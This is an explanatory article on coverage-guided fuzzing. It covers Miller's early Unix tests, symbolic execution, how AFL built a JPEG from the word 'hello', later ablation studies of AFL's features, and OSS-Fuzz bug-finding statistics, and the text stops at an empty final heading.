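# Coverage-guided fuzzing as mindless search for security flaws, and its blind spots

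## Fuzzing and the terms it uses

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is a way of finding faults in software. A fuzzer is a program that runs another program, the target, on very many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. The most common form today is coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the fuzzer records which parts of the target's code each input runs and keeps any input that runs the code in a new way, so that it can alter that input further. The fuzzer has no model of what the target is for. Even so, according to *Fuzzing*, a review of the field from Microsoft Research (Godefroid, 2020), the method has found thousands of security vulnerabilities since the early 2000s in software that handles documents, images, sound, video and network traffic. Some serious flaws have still gone undetected through years of fuzzing.

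### Parsers and memory errors

Fuzzing works best on parsers. A parser is the part of a program that reads a string of bytes and works out what to do with them. In a picture file, a few bytes near the start give the width and height, and others give the amount of data that follows. The parser uses these numbers, which were chosen by whoever made the file, to set aside memory and copy data. Godefroid notes that Windows alone supports more than 360 file formats. The millions of lines of code that read them are mostly C and C++ that programmers have been adding to for twenty years or more.

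The C function below parses a made-up format. A "note" is the letter N, then one byte giving the length of the text, then the text.

```c
int read_note(const uint8_t *in, size_t size) {
    char note[16];
    if (size < 2)
        return -1;
    if (in[0] != 'N')
        return -1;
    size_t len = in[1];
    memcpy(note, in + 2, len);
    return show(note, len);
}
```

The two `if` statements reject inputs that are too short or begin with the wrong letter. The function then takes the length from the file and copies that many bytes into `note`, which has room for 16, without checking that they fit. The length field is one byte, so it can hold any value up to 255. A length of 200 makes the function write 184 bytes past the end of the array. If the file holds fewer than 200 bytes of text, the function also reads past the end of the input and copies whatever comes next in memory. Both are memory-safety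 errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the object it is working on, or uses memory it has already freed. C leaves it to the programmer to prevent these errors.

The error becomes a vulnerability because a stranger can supply the file, and the victim may only have to open one document or web page to trigger it. The program usually stores the address where it will resume after the function ends close to local arrays such as `note`. An overlong copy can overwrite that address with bytes from the file, so the file's author may be able to choose the new address. Compilers and operating systems now include protections against this, but attackers have often found ways around them. A successful attacker can run their own code on the victim's machine. Less serious outcomes are a crash or a leak of internal data, for which the overlong read may be enough.

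### Miller's tests of Unix utilities

Barton Miller, a computer scientist, came to the idea of fuzzing in the autumn of 1988. He had logged in to his office computer from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line was adding stray characters to what he typed. He expected the stray characters but was surprised that they crashed programs, including text editors and network utilities. He offered the puzzle to his graduate class as a project, and one of the three teams that tried it succeeded. Miller recounts this in *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

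A program named `fuzz` generated random characters, and the students piped streams of 1,000 to 100,000 of them into ordinary Unix utilities such as mail programs, compilers and document formatters. Interactive programs such as editors needed a second tool that imitated a terminal. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989; published in a journal in 1990) covered 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix. The researchers classed each run as a crash, a hang or a success, where success meant only that the program ended normally. On the six systems they tested at any length, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial product testing, did only slightly better than the rest, with 12 failures among 49 utilities.

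Running off the end of an array, as `read_note` does, was one of the most common causes. The Internet worm of 1988 had entered machines through the same kind of mistake, using `gets`, a standard input routine that cannot check length. The random characters crashed two network programs through the same routine. They also produced inputs that a tester would be unlikely to write by hand, such as the string `!o%8f`, which crashed one version of the command shell `csh`. In that shell, an exclamation mark recalls the last command beginning with the characters that follow it. No such command existed, so the shell put the characters into an error message, and the printing routine treated `%8f` as an instruction to print a number, although none had been supplied.

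The technique still exposes failures that programs should no longer have. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reports that an updated version of the same simple tools made 12 percent of the utilities fail on Linux, 16 percent on macOS and 19 percent on FreeBSD. Pointer and array errors were still common causes.

### Blind search, coverage guidance and symbolic execution

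Miller's search was blind, meaning the result of one run did not affect the next input. Miller and colleagues described it as a "random walk through the state space" of the program. Blind search is good enough for `read_note`, because one random input in 256 begins with N and the next byte will usually be too large. It does badly when a program requires several particular bytes together. The manual for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler tools, includes a toy target that crashes only if its input begins with "HI!". A random three-byte string has about a one in 16.8 million chance of matching.

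Coverage-guided fuzzing finds the crash far sooner than a blind search because the toy target checks one letter at a time. The first input that starts with H runs code that no earlier input ran, so the fuzzer saves it and makes altered copies. Eventually one copy has I in second place, which runs more new code. Each letter takes perhaps hundreds or thousands of tries, and these add up instead of multiplying as they would in a blind search. In the run that LLVM prints, the last log entry before the crash is for input number 1,832. This figure slightly overstates how well coverage feedback works alone, since libFuzzer also uses the values that the target compares to guide its changes. AFL, the popular open-source fuzzer, relies on the same kind of coverage feedback.

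Symbolic execution solves equations where a fuzzer guesses. Godefroid illustrates it with a function much like this one:

```c
void check(int x) {
    int y = x + 3;
    if (y == 13)
        abort();
}
```

A random 32-bit number has one chance in 2³², about 4.3 billion, of triggering the abort. Coverage is no help either, since 9 and 5,000 take the same branch and nothing marks 9 as the nearer miss. A symbolic execution engine runs the function with x left as an unknown. After the first line, y stands for the expression x + 3. At the `if`, the engine splits the execution in two, as Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, describe, and notes on each side what must hold for a run to go that way: x + 3 = 13 on one, x + 3 ≠ 13 on the other. It then gives the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set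 of formulas, and the solver returns x = 10. (Godefroid's own version starts from an ordinary run with x = 0, collects the condition x + 3 ≠ 13 along the way and negates it. The answer is the same.)

In a longer program, the conditions accumulate along each route through the code, and the full list for one route is called its path condition. To reach the copying line in `read_note`, the size must be at least 2 and the first byte must be N. With the added condition that the second byte exceeds 16, the solver can produce a note that causes an overflow without any trial runs.

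King's *Symbolic execution and program testing* (1976) described running a program on symbols instead of numbers, but the theorem provers of the day were too weak for it. Bailey and Nicholas write in *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) that better solvers have since made it practical, though the number of paths through a program remains a severe limit. A parser that tests n bytes with one `if` each has up to 2ⁿ paths, so twenty tests can give more than a million, and a loop whose length depends on the input can give an unlimited number. Some arithmetic, such as multiplying unknowns, is also hard for solvers, and the symbolic execution engine needs a stand-in for the files, devices and network the program uses.

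Sources differ on how much these drawbacks matter in practice. Microsoft ran its symbolic tool, SAGE, on Windows 7 after its other methods had finished, and SAGE still found roughly a third of the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during development. Godefroid, who helped build SAGE, lists several later tools of the same kind. But according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter, no fuzzer in common use works this way. Part of the disagreement may be over definitions, since some tools run a fuzzer that needs little computation and call on a solver only when the fuzzer is stuck.

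### The parts of a fuzzing setup

To fuzz `read_note`, someone first has to connect it to a fuzzer. The connecting code is the harness. For libFuzzer it looks like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_note(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls the harness repeatedly with different bytes. According to the fuzzing handbook of the CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, most of the human work in fuzzing is writing the harness, which is commonly less than 100 lines long. The harness can pass the fuzzer's bytes unchanged to an image parser, but a network service may need one that first builds them into a well-formed request.

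A seed is an input for the fuzzer to alter. For example, a seed could be a valid five-byte note consisting of N, the number 3, and the letters "tea". The corpus is the collection of all the seeds, and it grows as the fuzzer adds inputs it generates.

The fuzzer tracks edges to decide what to add. A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, stretches of code that run straight through, and an edge is a jump from one block to another. Edges carry more information than blocks. In an example from LLVM, a function sets a value to zero if it receives a valid pointer and otherwise does nothing. A single run with a valid pointer executes every block but doesn't test the jump that skips the assignment.

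Not counting the code inside `show`, `read_note` has four edges, two out of each `if`. The seed "tea" takes two of them, the ones for "long enough" and "right letter". If the fuzzer changes the N to a Q, the function returns early through a new edge, so the fuzzer adds the altered input to the corpus. Cutting the seed down to one byte reaches the fourth edge, so that input is added too. After that, no input to this function can join the corpus by reaching new code.

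The fuzzer has still not found the bug. A note with 200 in its length field follows exactly the same edges as "tea", so coverage cannot distinguish the two. Coverage has led the fuzzer to the faulty line, but detecting the error requires a separate check. Without one, the program may show no sign of the error. A length of 17 writes one byte past the end of the array, and that byte may land in memory the program doesn't need. A length of 10 fits the array but makes the copy read seven bytes past the end of the input, which will almost certainly cause no visible failure.

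A sanitizer makes such errors visible. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the best known, adds checks to the target during compilation. These stop the program with an error report the first time it accesses memory outside an object or memory it has already released. AddressSanitizer typically halves the target's speed, and LLVM states that it raises no false alarms. With it, every value above 3 for the second byte of the "tea" note produces a report, which covers 252 of the 256 possible values. Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, advises against fuzzing without sanitizers for this reason.

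The oracle is the test for whether a run has gone wrong. Miller's oracle checked for a crash or a hang. libFuzzer's checks for a crash, a sanitizer report, a run longer than a set time (20 minutes by default), or a run that uses too much memory.

### What the search lacks and what people supply

The search is mindless both in how it changes inputs and in how it selects them. libFuzzer's log lists operations such as changing a byte, inserting one, erasing a few, or crossing two inputs. When one of these affects the second byte of a note, nothing in the fuzzer identifies that byte as a length. The fuzzer then keeps an input only if it changes the record of code reached. A person who read `read_note` would go straight to the unchecked copy. The fuzzer reaches it by the same process that leads to the harmless early returns, and nothing in that process favors the copy.

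People add a good deal of knowledge to this loop from outside. The harness determines which code can run. Well-formed seeds supply the structure of the input format, which is not built into the fuzzer. Without them, Godefroid warns, random changes will very likely produce garbage that the target rejects at once. His sample fuzzer alters at most about one byte in a thousand, so most of the seed's structure survives. For text formats with strict syntax, such as JavaScript, even good seeds are often not enough, so people write a grammar from which the fuzzer generates its inputs.

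People also decide what the oracle counts as a failure, and they usually choose a crude test of whether the program crashes or hangs. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter gives the example of a Java compiler that would pass this test even if it responded to a program by printing the Gettysburg Address in Latin.

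## How AFL built a JPEG image from the word "hello"

AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) is one of the most widely used and copied fuzzers. Michał Zalewski, a security researcher then at Google, released it in 2013. Earlier fuzzers had also measured coverage, but AFL combined this with a better rule for choosing which inputs to keep. By August 2014, when Zalewski announced the tool on a security mailing list in *(kind of) new tool* (2014), it had found several security flaws in image parsers. That November, he ran it on an image parser without giving it an image to start from.

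### The run, step by step

Zalewski describes the run in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). The only seed was a text file containing the word "hello". AFL fed altered copies of it to djpeg, a small program that decodes JPEG images. Given the unaltered file, djpeg reported that it was not a JPEG file because it started with 0x68 0x65, the base-16 codes for h and e. A fuzzer without feedback would have had to get dozens of bytes right by chance before djpeg produced a picture.

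AFL's first useful change was to replace the h with 0xff. The error message stayed the same except for the byte it quoted, so a person watching the output would have seen no progress. Inside djpeg, however, the run had taken a new edge. The check looks roughly like this:

```c
if (first != 0xff || second != 0xd8)
    reject("Not a JPEG file");
```

In C, a program evaluates the right half of an "or" only when the left half is false. The compiler therefore turns this one line into two branches, and a file starting with 0xff passes the first but fails at the second. AFL saved such a file as a new seed about a millisecond into the run, by Zalewski's account. The file's name shows that AFL made it by writing the number −1, which is 0xff in a single byte, over the first byte. AFL tries −1 early on any file because programs often mishandle it, so it was partly luck that this was also the value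 a JPEG needs first.

AFL then made altered copies of the new seed, and one of them had 0xd8 as its second byte. Every JPEG file begins with the bytes 0xff 0xd8. The error was now that the file ended too soon and contained no image.

The rest of the format offered many more steps of the same size. A JPEG file consists of sections, each starting with 0xff and a second byte that gives the section's type. Zalewski's *AFL dictionary for JPEG images*, a list of byte strings for fuzzing image decoders, has twelve of these two-byte markers. A decoder reads the second byte and jumps to the code for that type, so a single correct byte can open up a new part of the program. One early file caused an error about two start markers. Much later, file 1,005 reached the code for quantization tables, which hold numbers the decoder needs to restore the picture's detail, but failed because it referred to a table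 it did not contain. AFL had made this file by joining parts of files 262 and 979.

AFL joined file 1,005 to file 1,270 to make file 1,282, which djpeg decoded. This seems to be the first image that Zalewski describes, a blank gray strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. The decoded output was 7,069 bytes, the size of such a strip at three bytes per pixel plus a 13-byte header. AFL had taken about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million runs of djpeg to produce this image.

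AFL then used the strip as a seed and quickly produced a variety of other images. Some used rarer versions of the format, and a tester would otherwise have had to collect sample files of these. Zalewski had not adapted AFL to JPEG in any way. The same procedure produced GIF images from a GIF library, valid scripts from the command shell bash, and executable files for several kinds of computer.

### How AFL records a run

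AFL inserts a few instructions at each branch point when it compiles the target. Zalewski's own account of them survives as AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, on the site of the project that continues AFL. With simpler names, they amount to three lines:

```c
here = RANDOM_ID;
map[here ^ previous]++;
previous = here >> 1;
```

The compiler assigns each branch point a random number. The map is a 64 kB block of 65,536 one-byte counters, in memory that the target and the fuzzer share. When the target reaches a branch point, it combines that point's number with the previous point's number using "exclusive or" (written `^`), which gives a 1 wherever two binary numbers differ. The result is the position of a counter in the map, and the target adds one to that counter, so each counter stands for an edge.

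The last line shifts the number one binary place to the right before the next jump, which lets AFL distinguish the direction of a jump. Without the shift, exclusive or on two blocks numbered 1100 and 1010 in binary gives 0110 in either order, so jumps in both directions would add to the same counter. With the shift, a jump from 1100 to 1010 gives 0110 ^ 1010 = 1100, and the return jump gives 0101 ^ 1100 = 1001. The shift also separates short loops in which a block jumps back to itself, which would otherwise all give zero.

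The small map makes AFL fast because it fits in the processor's cache and AFL can examine it in microseconds. But because the map is small, two edges sometimes share a counter, and AFL may then overlook the first use of one of them. By Zalewski's figures, 7 percent of edges share a counter in a program with 10,000 branch points, and 30 percent do in one with 50,000. Most targets had between 2,000 and 10,000 branch points.

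AFL also uses the counts, sorted into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a block that always ran once now runs twice, its count moves to a new bucket, but a loop that goes from 47 runs to 48 stays in the same one. Each counter holds one byte, so a count of 256 wraps around to zero and AFL can miss it, which Zalewski accepted as a rare loss.

With buckets, AFL can detect progress that it would miss if it recorded edges alone. The function `read_note` copies its text with `memcpy`, so a length of 200 leaves the same record as a length of 3. If the programmer had instead written the copy as a loop inside the function, one byte per turn, longer notes would push the loop's counter into the buckets for 4–7, 8–15 and 16–31. AFL would keep each of these notes in turn as a seed, although none reaches new code, and so work up to lengths of 17 and more, which overflow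 the array.

### Which inputs AFL keeps

AFL keeps a record of every edge and bucket that any run has reached. After each run, it compares that run's map with the record. The comparison function, reproduced in *AFL Internals*, returns 2 if the run took a new edge, 1 if it only moved a known edge into a new bucket, and 0 otherwise. If the result is above 0, AFL adds the input to its corpus, which is arranged as a queue.

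The rule ignores the route as a whole. Zalewski gives an example with blocks named by letters. Suppose AFL has already recorded these two runs:

```text
A → B → C → D → E
A → B → C → A → E
```

A third run goes A → B → C → A → B → C → A → B → C → D → E. Its route is new, but every jump in it has occurred before, so a fuzzer that tracked only edge coverage would discard it. AFL keeps it because it also counts how often each jump occurs, and the jump from A to B now occurs three times instead of once. AFL would also keep a run that went around the loop 50 times, but after that it would discard one that went around 51 times.

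This avoids the explosion of paths that limits symbolic execution. The twenty tests that can give a symbolic execution engine more than a million paths have only 40 edges. AFL's map has 65,536 counters with eight buckets each, so it can never keep more than 524,288 inputs for novelty. For most targets, the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. New edges account for 10 to 30 percent of these, and new buckets for the rest.

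When AFL adds a new input to its queue, it keeps the old ones. Zalewski contrasts this with earlier genetic fuzzers, some of which evolved a single file toward maximum coverage. A file format may have features that cannot occur together, and a fuzzer with only one file has to give up one such feature to explore another. AFL could combine files 262 and 979 in the JPEG run because it had kept both.

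### Mutation, splicing and culling

*Registered Report* (Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, 2022) describes the fixed series of changes that AFL first makes to each new seed. AFL flips between 1 and 32 bits at a time, moving along the file. It then adds and subtracts numbers up to 35 and writes in values that programs tend to mishandle, such as 0, 1 and the largest integer. If the user has supplied a dictionary of byte strings, AFL also inserts those at each position.

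AFL follows the fixed series with a random stage called havoc. It makes between 2 and 128 changes at once, at random places, and can overwrite or insert whole blocks. The file names from the JPEG run show that 0xff came from the fixed series and 0xd8 from a havoc round of sixteen changes. AFL can also splice seeds, joining part of one to part of another and putting the result through havoc. By default, it starts splicing only after it has gone through the entire queue without finding anything new.

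Apart from the dictionary, none of these operations depends on the file format, and AFL rarely uses what it has recorded about the target to choose where to make a change. One exception is that if changing a region of a file never affects the map, AFL can skip that region for the rest of the fixed series. This saves 10 to 40 percent of the runs on wordy text formats.

As the queue grows, newer seeds often cover everything that their ancestors did, so AFL focuses on a smaller favored set. For each edge, it finds the seed that takes the edge with the best combination of short running time and small size. From these seeds, it picks a set that covers all known edges and is usually a fifth to a tenth as large as the full queue. While any favored seed is still waiting for its first turn, AFL skips the other seeds 99 percent of the time, but it does not delete them.

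Other parts of AFL make it faster. It removes blocks from a seed when doing so leaves the map unchanged, because the target processes short files faster and mutations are less likely to hit irrelevant bytes. It abandons runs that take more than about five times as long as usual. It copies a process that has already started instead of launching the target each time, which typically speeds up fast targets by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

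### Large steps and small ones

AFL could build a JPEG because the decoder checks its input in small pieces. Suppose a program instead compared four bytes at once and continued only if all four were right. A guess with three correct bytes would then look the same as a guess with none. There are 256⁴ = 2³² possible values, about 4.3 billion, so random guessing would take that many tries on average, or about five days at 10,000 runs a second.

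Now suppose the program compares one byte at a time, with a branch after each, like the toy target that crashes on "HI!". Each byte takes about 256 tries, so all four take about 1,024, or a tenth of a second. The branches provide a partial-progress signal, which is feedback showing that a search has moved closer to its goal before reaching it. The time saved grows quickly with the number of bytes. At the same speed, guessing eight bytes all at once takes 58 million years, while the stepwise search takes a fifth of a second.

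The calculation assumes that every mutation changes the right bytes and nothing else, but in a real file the fuzzer also has to find those bytes. If the file is 1,000 bytes long and the fuzzer changes one random byte per try, each step takes about 1,000 times as long, and the four steps together need about a million tries, or less than two minutes. Passing the all-at-once check by overwriting four adjacent bytes at a random position in the same file would take nearly 14 years. Having to find the right position slows both searches by about the same factor.

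The JPEG run needed far more tries than either stepwise figure. A valid image requires many markers, along with lengths and tables that agree with one another, and AFL had to divide its time between a promising seed and more than a thousand others. The run was still possible because AFL could make progress step by step.

### The GNU patch experiment

Zalewski also measured how much each part of the feedback contributed, using GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes, called a diff, to a file. Diffs come in several formats. The only seed was a dummy text file, and each guided version of the fuzzer made one pass through its queue. Zalewski ran a fuzzer that ignored coverage twice, once for a single round and once for about as many cycles as the guided versions needed.

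| How the fuzzer chose what to keep | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best file produced |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Seed file only | 156 | 163 | none |
| Blind, one round | 182 | 205 | first 2 bytes of a diff |
| Blind, long run | 228 | 265 | first 4 bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | almost valid diff |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | valid diff with one chunk |
| New edges and hit counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | valid diff with four chunks |

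The long blind run reached 102 edges beyond those of the seed, and AFL reached 2,434. Keeping inputs that reach new blocks, the crudest form of feedback, accounts for a good part of the difference. Keeping inputs that reach new edges instead nearly doubled the number of edges reached, with the same mutations.

AFL's advantage over blind fuzzing shrinks when both start from a good seed. In a second experiment, Zalewski gave the fuzzer a valid diff and restricted it to simple, fixed changes that could not alter the file's length. Blind fuzzing now reached 1,409 edges to AFL's 2,040, or about 70 percent as many, compared with 10 percent when both began with plain text. Much of the work in the first experiment must have been getting from plain text to something that patch would recognize, which a person can do by supplying a file. Only the full AFL method found a crash in the second experiment,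 and one crash is too few to show much about finding bugs. Both experiments also used a single program, and AFL's author ran them.

### Which parts of AFL matter

Fioraldi and colleagues did the broader test, altering one feature of AFL at a time and comparing each altered version with the original on FuzzBench, a Google service for evaluating fuzzers. They planned to run every version 20 times on each of 25 programs known to contain bugs, and each run lasted 23 hours. The 2022 report covers two features, and the full study, *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2023), covers nine.

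AFL's performance depends heavily on its rule for keeping inputs. One altered version dropped the search for novelty and kept only inputs that improved on a single score, which rose with the number of code blocks an input ran and how often it ran them. According to FuzzBench's *fitness report*, this version found 147 distinct bugs, while ordinary AFL found 179. Its coverage averaged 68 percent of the highest level that any run reached, compared with 91 percent for AFL. On a video decoder, the figures were 7 percent and 82 percent. A version that used both rules performed about as well as AFL, so adding the score to the search for novelty made little difference.

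The result was reversed on PHP, a programming language whose interpreter was one of the targets. The version that used only the score found 12 bugs there and AFL found 4, even though AFL covered much more of the code. Fioraldi and colleagues think that the bugs lay in code near the starting seeds, behind conditions that take many tries to satisfy. AFL kept moving on to new code, while the other version hardly progressed beyond the code that the seeds already covered and so spent its time there.

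The case for hit counts is weaker than the experiment with GNU patch suggested. In FuzzBench's *edges report*, the original AFL found 179 bugs and a version without hit counts found 181, but the results differed widely between targets. On the video decoder, hit counts raised typical coverage from 7 to 79 percent of the maximum and the number of bugs from 1 to 11. On PHP's parser, AFL found 6 bugs with hit counts and 12 without. With eight buckets per edge, AFL keeps many seeds that differ only slightly, and fuzzing these near-copies leaves less time for the rest of the queue. Fioraldi and colleagues recommend running both versions side by side.

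The other features, except splicing, made less difference. The figures below come from FuzzBench's *culling report*, *score report*, *splicing report* and *collisions report*.

| Change to AFL | Bugs found by AFL | Bugs found after the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| No favored set of seeds | 277 | 264 |
| Favored set chosen without regard to speed and size | 277 | 282 |
| Random amount of havoc per seed, in place of AFL's formula | 277 | 271 |
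| Splicing used as an ordinary mutation from the start | 259 | 287 |
| Map in which edges never share a counter | 277 | 276 |

AFL's formula for dividing its time among seeds uses running time, coverage, and how many generations separate a seed from the original. A version that used a random number instead found nearly as many bugs. A difference this small may not be meaningful, because the totals count every distinct bug found in any run, and many of the planned runs are missing from the data. On one image decoder, the random version has 6 runs and AFL has 18. The difference for splicing is larger, which fits the JPEG run, where a splice produced the first image.

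### The CDATA case

Zalewski ended the account of the JPEG run with an example of a check that AFL would probably never pass:

```c
if (strcmp(header.magic_password, "h4ck3d by p1gZ"))
    goto terminate_now;
```

The C function `strcmp` compares two strings and returns zero only if they match. The password is a magic value, a fixed multi-byte constant that an input must contain for the program to continue. Guessing its 14 characters all at once would take about 2¹¹² tries. For the same reason, Zalewski did not expect AFL to generate PNG images, which begin with eight fixed bytes, or nontrivial web pages.

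A second post by Zalewski, *afl-fuzz*, reports results that cast doubt on this. AFL had managed to produce ELF files, the usual format for programs on Linux, which start with a four-byte magic value. That might have been luck, since AFL can run a fast target billions of times a day. The next result could not be. Zalewski had started AFL on xmllint, a program that checks files in the text format XML, with this seed:

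```xml
<a b="c">d</a>
```

After two days on one machine, AFL produced a test case (number 4,641) containing a CDATA section, a part of an XML file that the parser treats as plain text. Such a section must begin with the nine characters `<![CDATA[`. Guessing all nine at once, at 10,000 tries a second, would take about 15 billion years.

The queue showed that AFL had not guessed them together. It contained earlier files with `<![`, then `<![C`, `<![CD`, `<![CDA` and `<![CDAT`. Somewhere in the compiled program, each character had a branch of its own. Zalewski offers two explanations. AFL asks the compiler for heavy optimization, and a compiler may replace a call to `strcmp` with direct comparisons if the fixed string is short. For the string "foo", the result is equivalent to this:

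```c
if (buf[0] != 'f') goto different;
if (buf[1] != 'o') goto different;
if (buf[2] != 'o') goto different;
if (buf[3] != 0)   goto different;
```

The security researcher Ben Hawkes spotted the other possibility, that the XML library's programmers had written some comparisons this way themselves, probably to make the parser faster. The sequence of files in the queue fits both explanations. Either way, AFL got its partial-progress signal from a speed optimization. Zalewski had added the optimization setting because it was easy to try, and he called the result "a bit spooky" because AFL had worked around one of its deliberate design limits.

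The source code was a poor guide to what the search could do, because AFL runs the compiled program. There, the comparison of a whole string may be nine easy steps, even though someone reading the source would reasonably conclude that random changes will not get past it. A different compiler or setting could leave the call to `strcmp` intact, and the steps would disappear without any change to the source.

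Zalewski regarded the CDATA result mainly as a curiosity. Much text-based syntax would remain out of AFL's reach, and a tool built around a template of the format would often use computer time better. AFL can partly deal with magic values, but only if a seed already contains them. If changing any byte in a stretch of the file always alters the route in the same way, the stretch is probably a fixed string, and AFL copies it into an automatic dictionary to try elsewhere. Zalewski had also written a demonstration that replaced `strcmp` and similar functions with slower versions that compare one byte at a time, but he had not built it into the fuzzer.

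Numbers are harder than strings. Zalewski's second example of an impassable check compares a four-byte integer:

```c
if (header.magic_value == 0x12345678)
    goto terminate_now;
```

A processor normally compares all four bytes in one instruction, followed by one branch, so AFL has no intermediate steps to save. Later fuzzers split such comparisons into single bytes or pass them to a constraint solver.

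## OSS-Fuzz: thousands of vulnerabilities and the rising cost of the next one

Zalewski's JPEG run took six hours on one machine. Google has run the same kind of search on widely used open-source software every day since December 2016, through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Five months after launch, the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion inputs a day and had found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, according to *OSS-Fuzz: Five months later, and rewarding projects* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017). By May 2025, the date of the latest totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

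### From harness to bug report

Google accepts established projects into OSS-Fuzz that matter to infrastructure and user security. It considers how exposed a project is to remote attack and how many users and other projects depend on it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a page about a similar service that uses language models, quotes these criteria. The developers of an enrolled project write the harnesses and supply the build instructions, but some projects still have large parts that no harness reaches.

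Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, describe how OSS-Fuzz then regularly fetches the project's current code and compiles it with the harnesses. ClusterFuzz, a system that spreads the work over many machines, downloads the compiled code and a corpus. It then runs a coverage-guided fuzzer (libFuzzer, AFL++ or Honggfuzz) with sanitizers to expose memory errors. A session typically lasts about ten minutes, and about 98 percent of projects have one session a day. ClusterFuzz also trims the corpus to a small set of inputs that preserves its coverage.

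If an input crashes the target, ClusterFuzz automatically files a bug report. The report gives the harness, the type of crash, and the range of code revisions in which the bug first appeared. It stays private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days have passed. When a later version no longer crashes on the same input, ClusterFuzz adds the range of revisions that contains the fix to the report.

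Automatic reports can outnumber the distinct flaws they describe. ClusterFuzz recognizes duplicates by a signature derived from the stack trace, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes a report on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google also fuzzes through ClusterFuzz. ClusterFuzz filed the report in May 2026 and closed it the same day because the crash had gone away. Most likely, a developer had just fixed the same bug under another report with a slightly different stack trace. One fuzzer produced 178 vulnerability reports on V8 in six months. After Groß removed duplicates, reports of intended behavior and reports that no fix referred to, 37 were left.

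### When in a project's life the bugs appear

In a 2025 study, Shirai and colleagues collected OSS-Fuzz's build logs, coverage reports and bug reports up to January 2025. They kept the 878 projects for which OSS-Fuzz had measured coverage at least 365 times, which had about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in total. They then calculated the share of projects in which fuzzing found a bug in the first session, the second, and so on.

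Fuzzing found a bug in 36 percent of projects in the first session and 20 percent in the second. The share first dropped below 5 percent at session 26, then stayed around a median of 2.19 percent for more than two thousand sessions. At that rate, a project with one session a day has one that finds a bug about every 46 days.

The early peak consists of bugs that were in the code before anyone fuzzed it. If the code never changed, the rate should keep falling toward zero, so the level stretch that follows suggests that developers keep adding new bugs. Earlier research supports this. According to a summary in *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026), Zhu and colleagues traced 77 percent of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs to recent code changes, and this share rose the longer a project had been enrolled. Studies disagree about how long the bugs last. Ding and colleagues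 found a median of 5 days between a bug's introduction and its detection, while Keller and colleagues found a median lifespan of 324 days, with a fix about 2 days after detection. The two groups may have dated the bugs' introduction differently.

Across all projects, median coverage rose almost without interruption as sessions accumulated, but within a typical project it showed almost no consistent trend. The rank correlation between session number and coverage, which is 1 if both always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises, had a median of 0.006. In the encryption library mbedtls it was −0.99, because the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzers ran stayed nearly the same. The rise across projects may partly reflect which projects remain in the sample. Only projects that enrolled early have reached a two-thousandth session, and if they had better harnesses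 from the start, the median would rise even if no project improved.

Shirai and colleagues could match 5,465 bug reports to coverage measurements of the same version of the code. They compared the sessions that produced these reports with sessions that found nothing.

| Change in lines covered | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
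| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Bugs turn up more often when coverage changes, whether it rises or falls. Coverage does not normally fall when a fuzzer runs on an unchanged program, so the decreases probably come from large changes to the code. Such changes can also introduce bugs, so part of the link between coverage and bugs may come from the developers' work rather than the fuzzer's exploration. Some of the decreases may also be measurement errors, because OSS-Fuzz loses the coverage that a run recorded before a crash, as Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) point out in *The Things That Count*. In about a fifth of the successful sessions, the number of lines covered did not change. The overflow in `read_note` would be a find of this kind, since an overlong note runs the same lines as a valid one.

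### Differences between programming languages

Shirai and colleagues (2026) sorted 61,444 bugs from 559 OSS-Fuzz projects by each project's main language. The rate of finds was similar across languages, with a median of about 0.02 bugs per build and a range from 0.014 for Python to about 0.025 for C++ and Rust. Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, and OSS-Fuzz classed fewer than 10 percent of the Rust bugs as vulnerabilities, compared with about 23 percent across all languages. In C and C++, about half the bugs were failures to manage memory and other resources, a category that includes buffer overflows, timeouts and running out of memory. In Python, 79 percent were control-flow errors such as failed internal checks and runaway recursion.

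Java had the largest share of vulnerabilities, at 46 percent, but OSS-Fuzz rated nearly all of them as medium severity. In the other languages, most vulnerabilities had one of the two highest ratings. An automatic classifier assigns these ratings, so they are a rough guide to what an attacker could do with a bug.

The study also measured how much newly changed code the fuzzers ran. The median was 30 percent for Go projects and 23 percent for Python projects, but below 10 percent for C, C++, Java and Rust. In a typical C project, the fuzzers had not run most of the newly changed lines by the time OSS-Fuzz measured coverage, even though most bugs come from recent changes. Despite Python's higher coverage of new code, bugs in Python projects took a median of 27 days to surface, compared with 7 days in C, 9.5 in C++ and 3 to 4 in Java and Rust. Shirai and colleagues have no firm explanation for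 Python's delay.

### Why each further bug costs more

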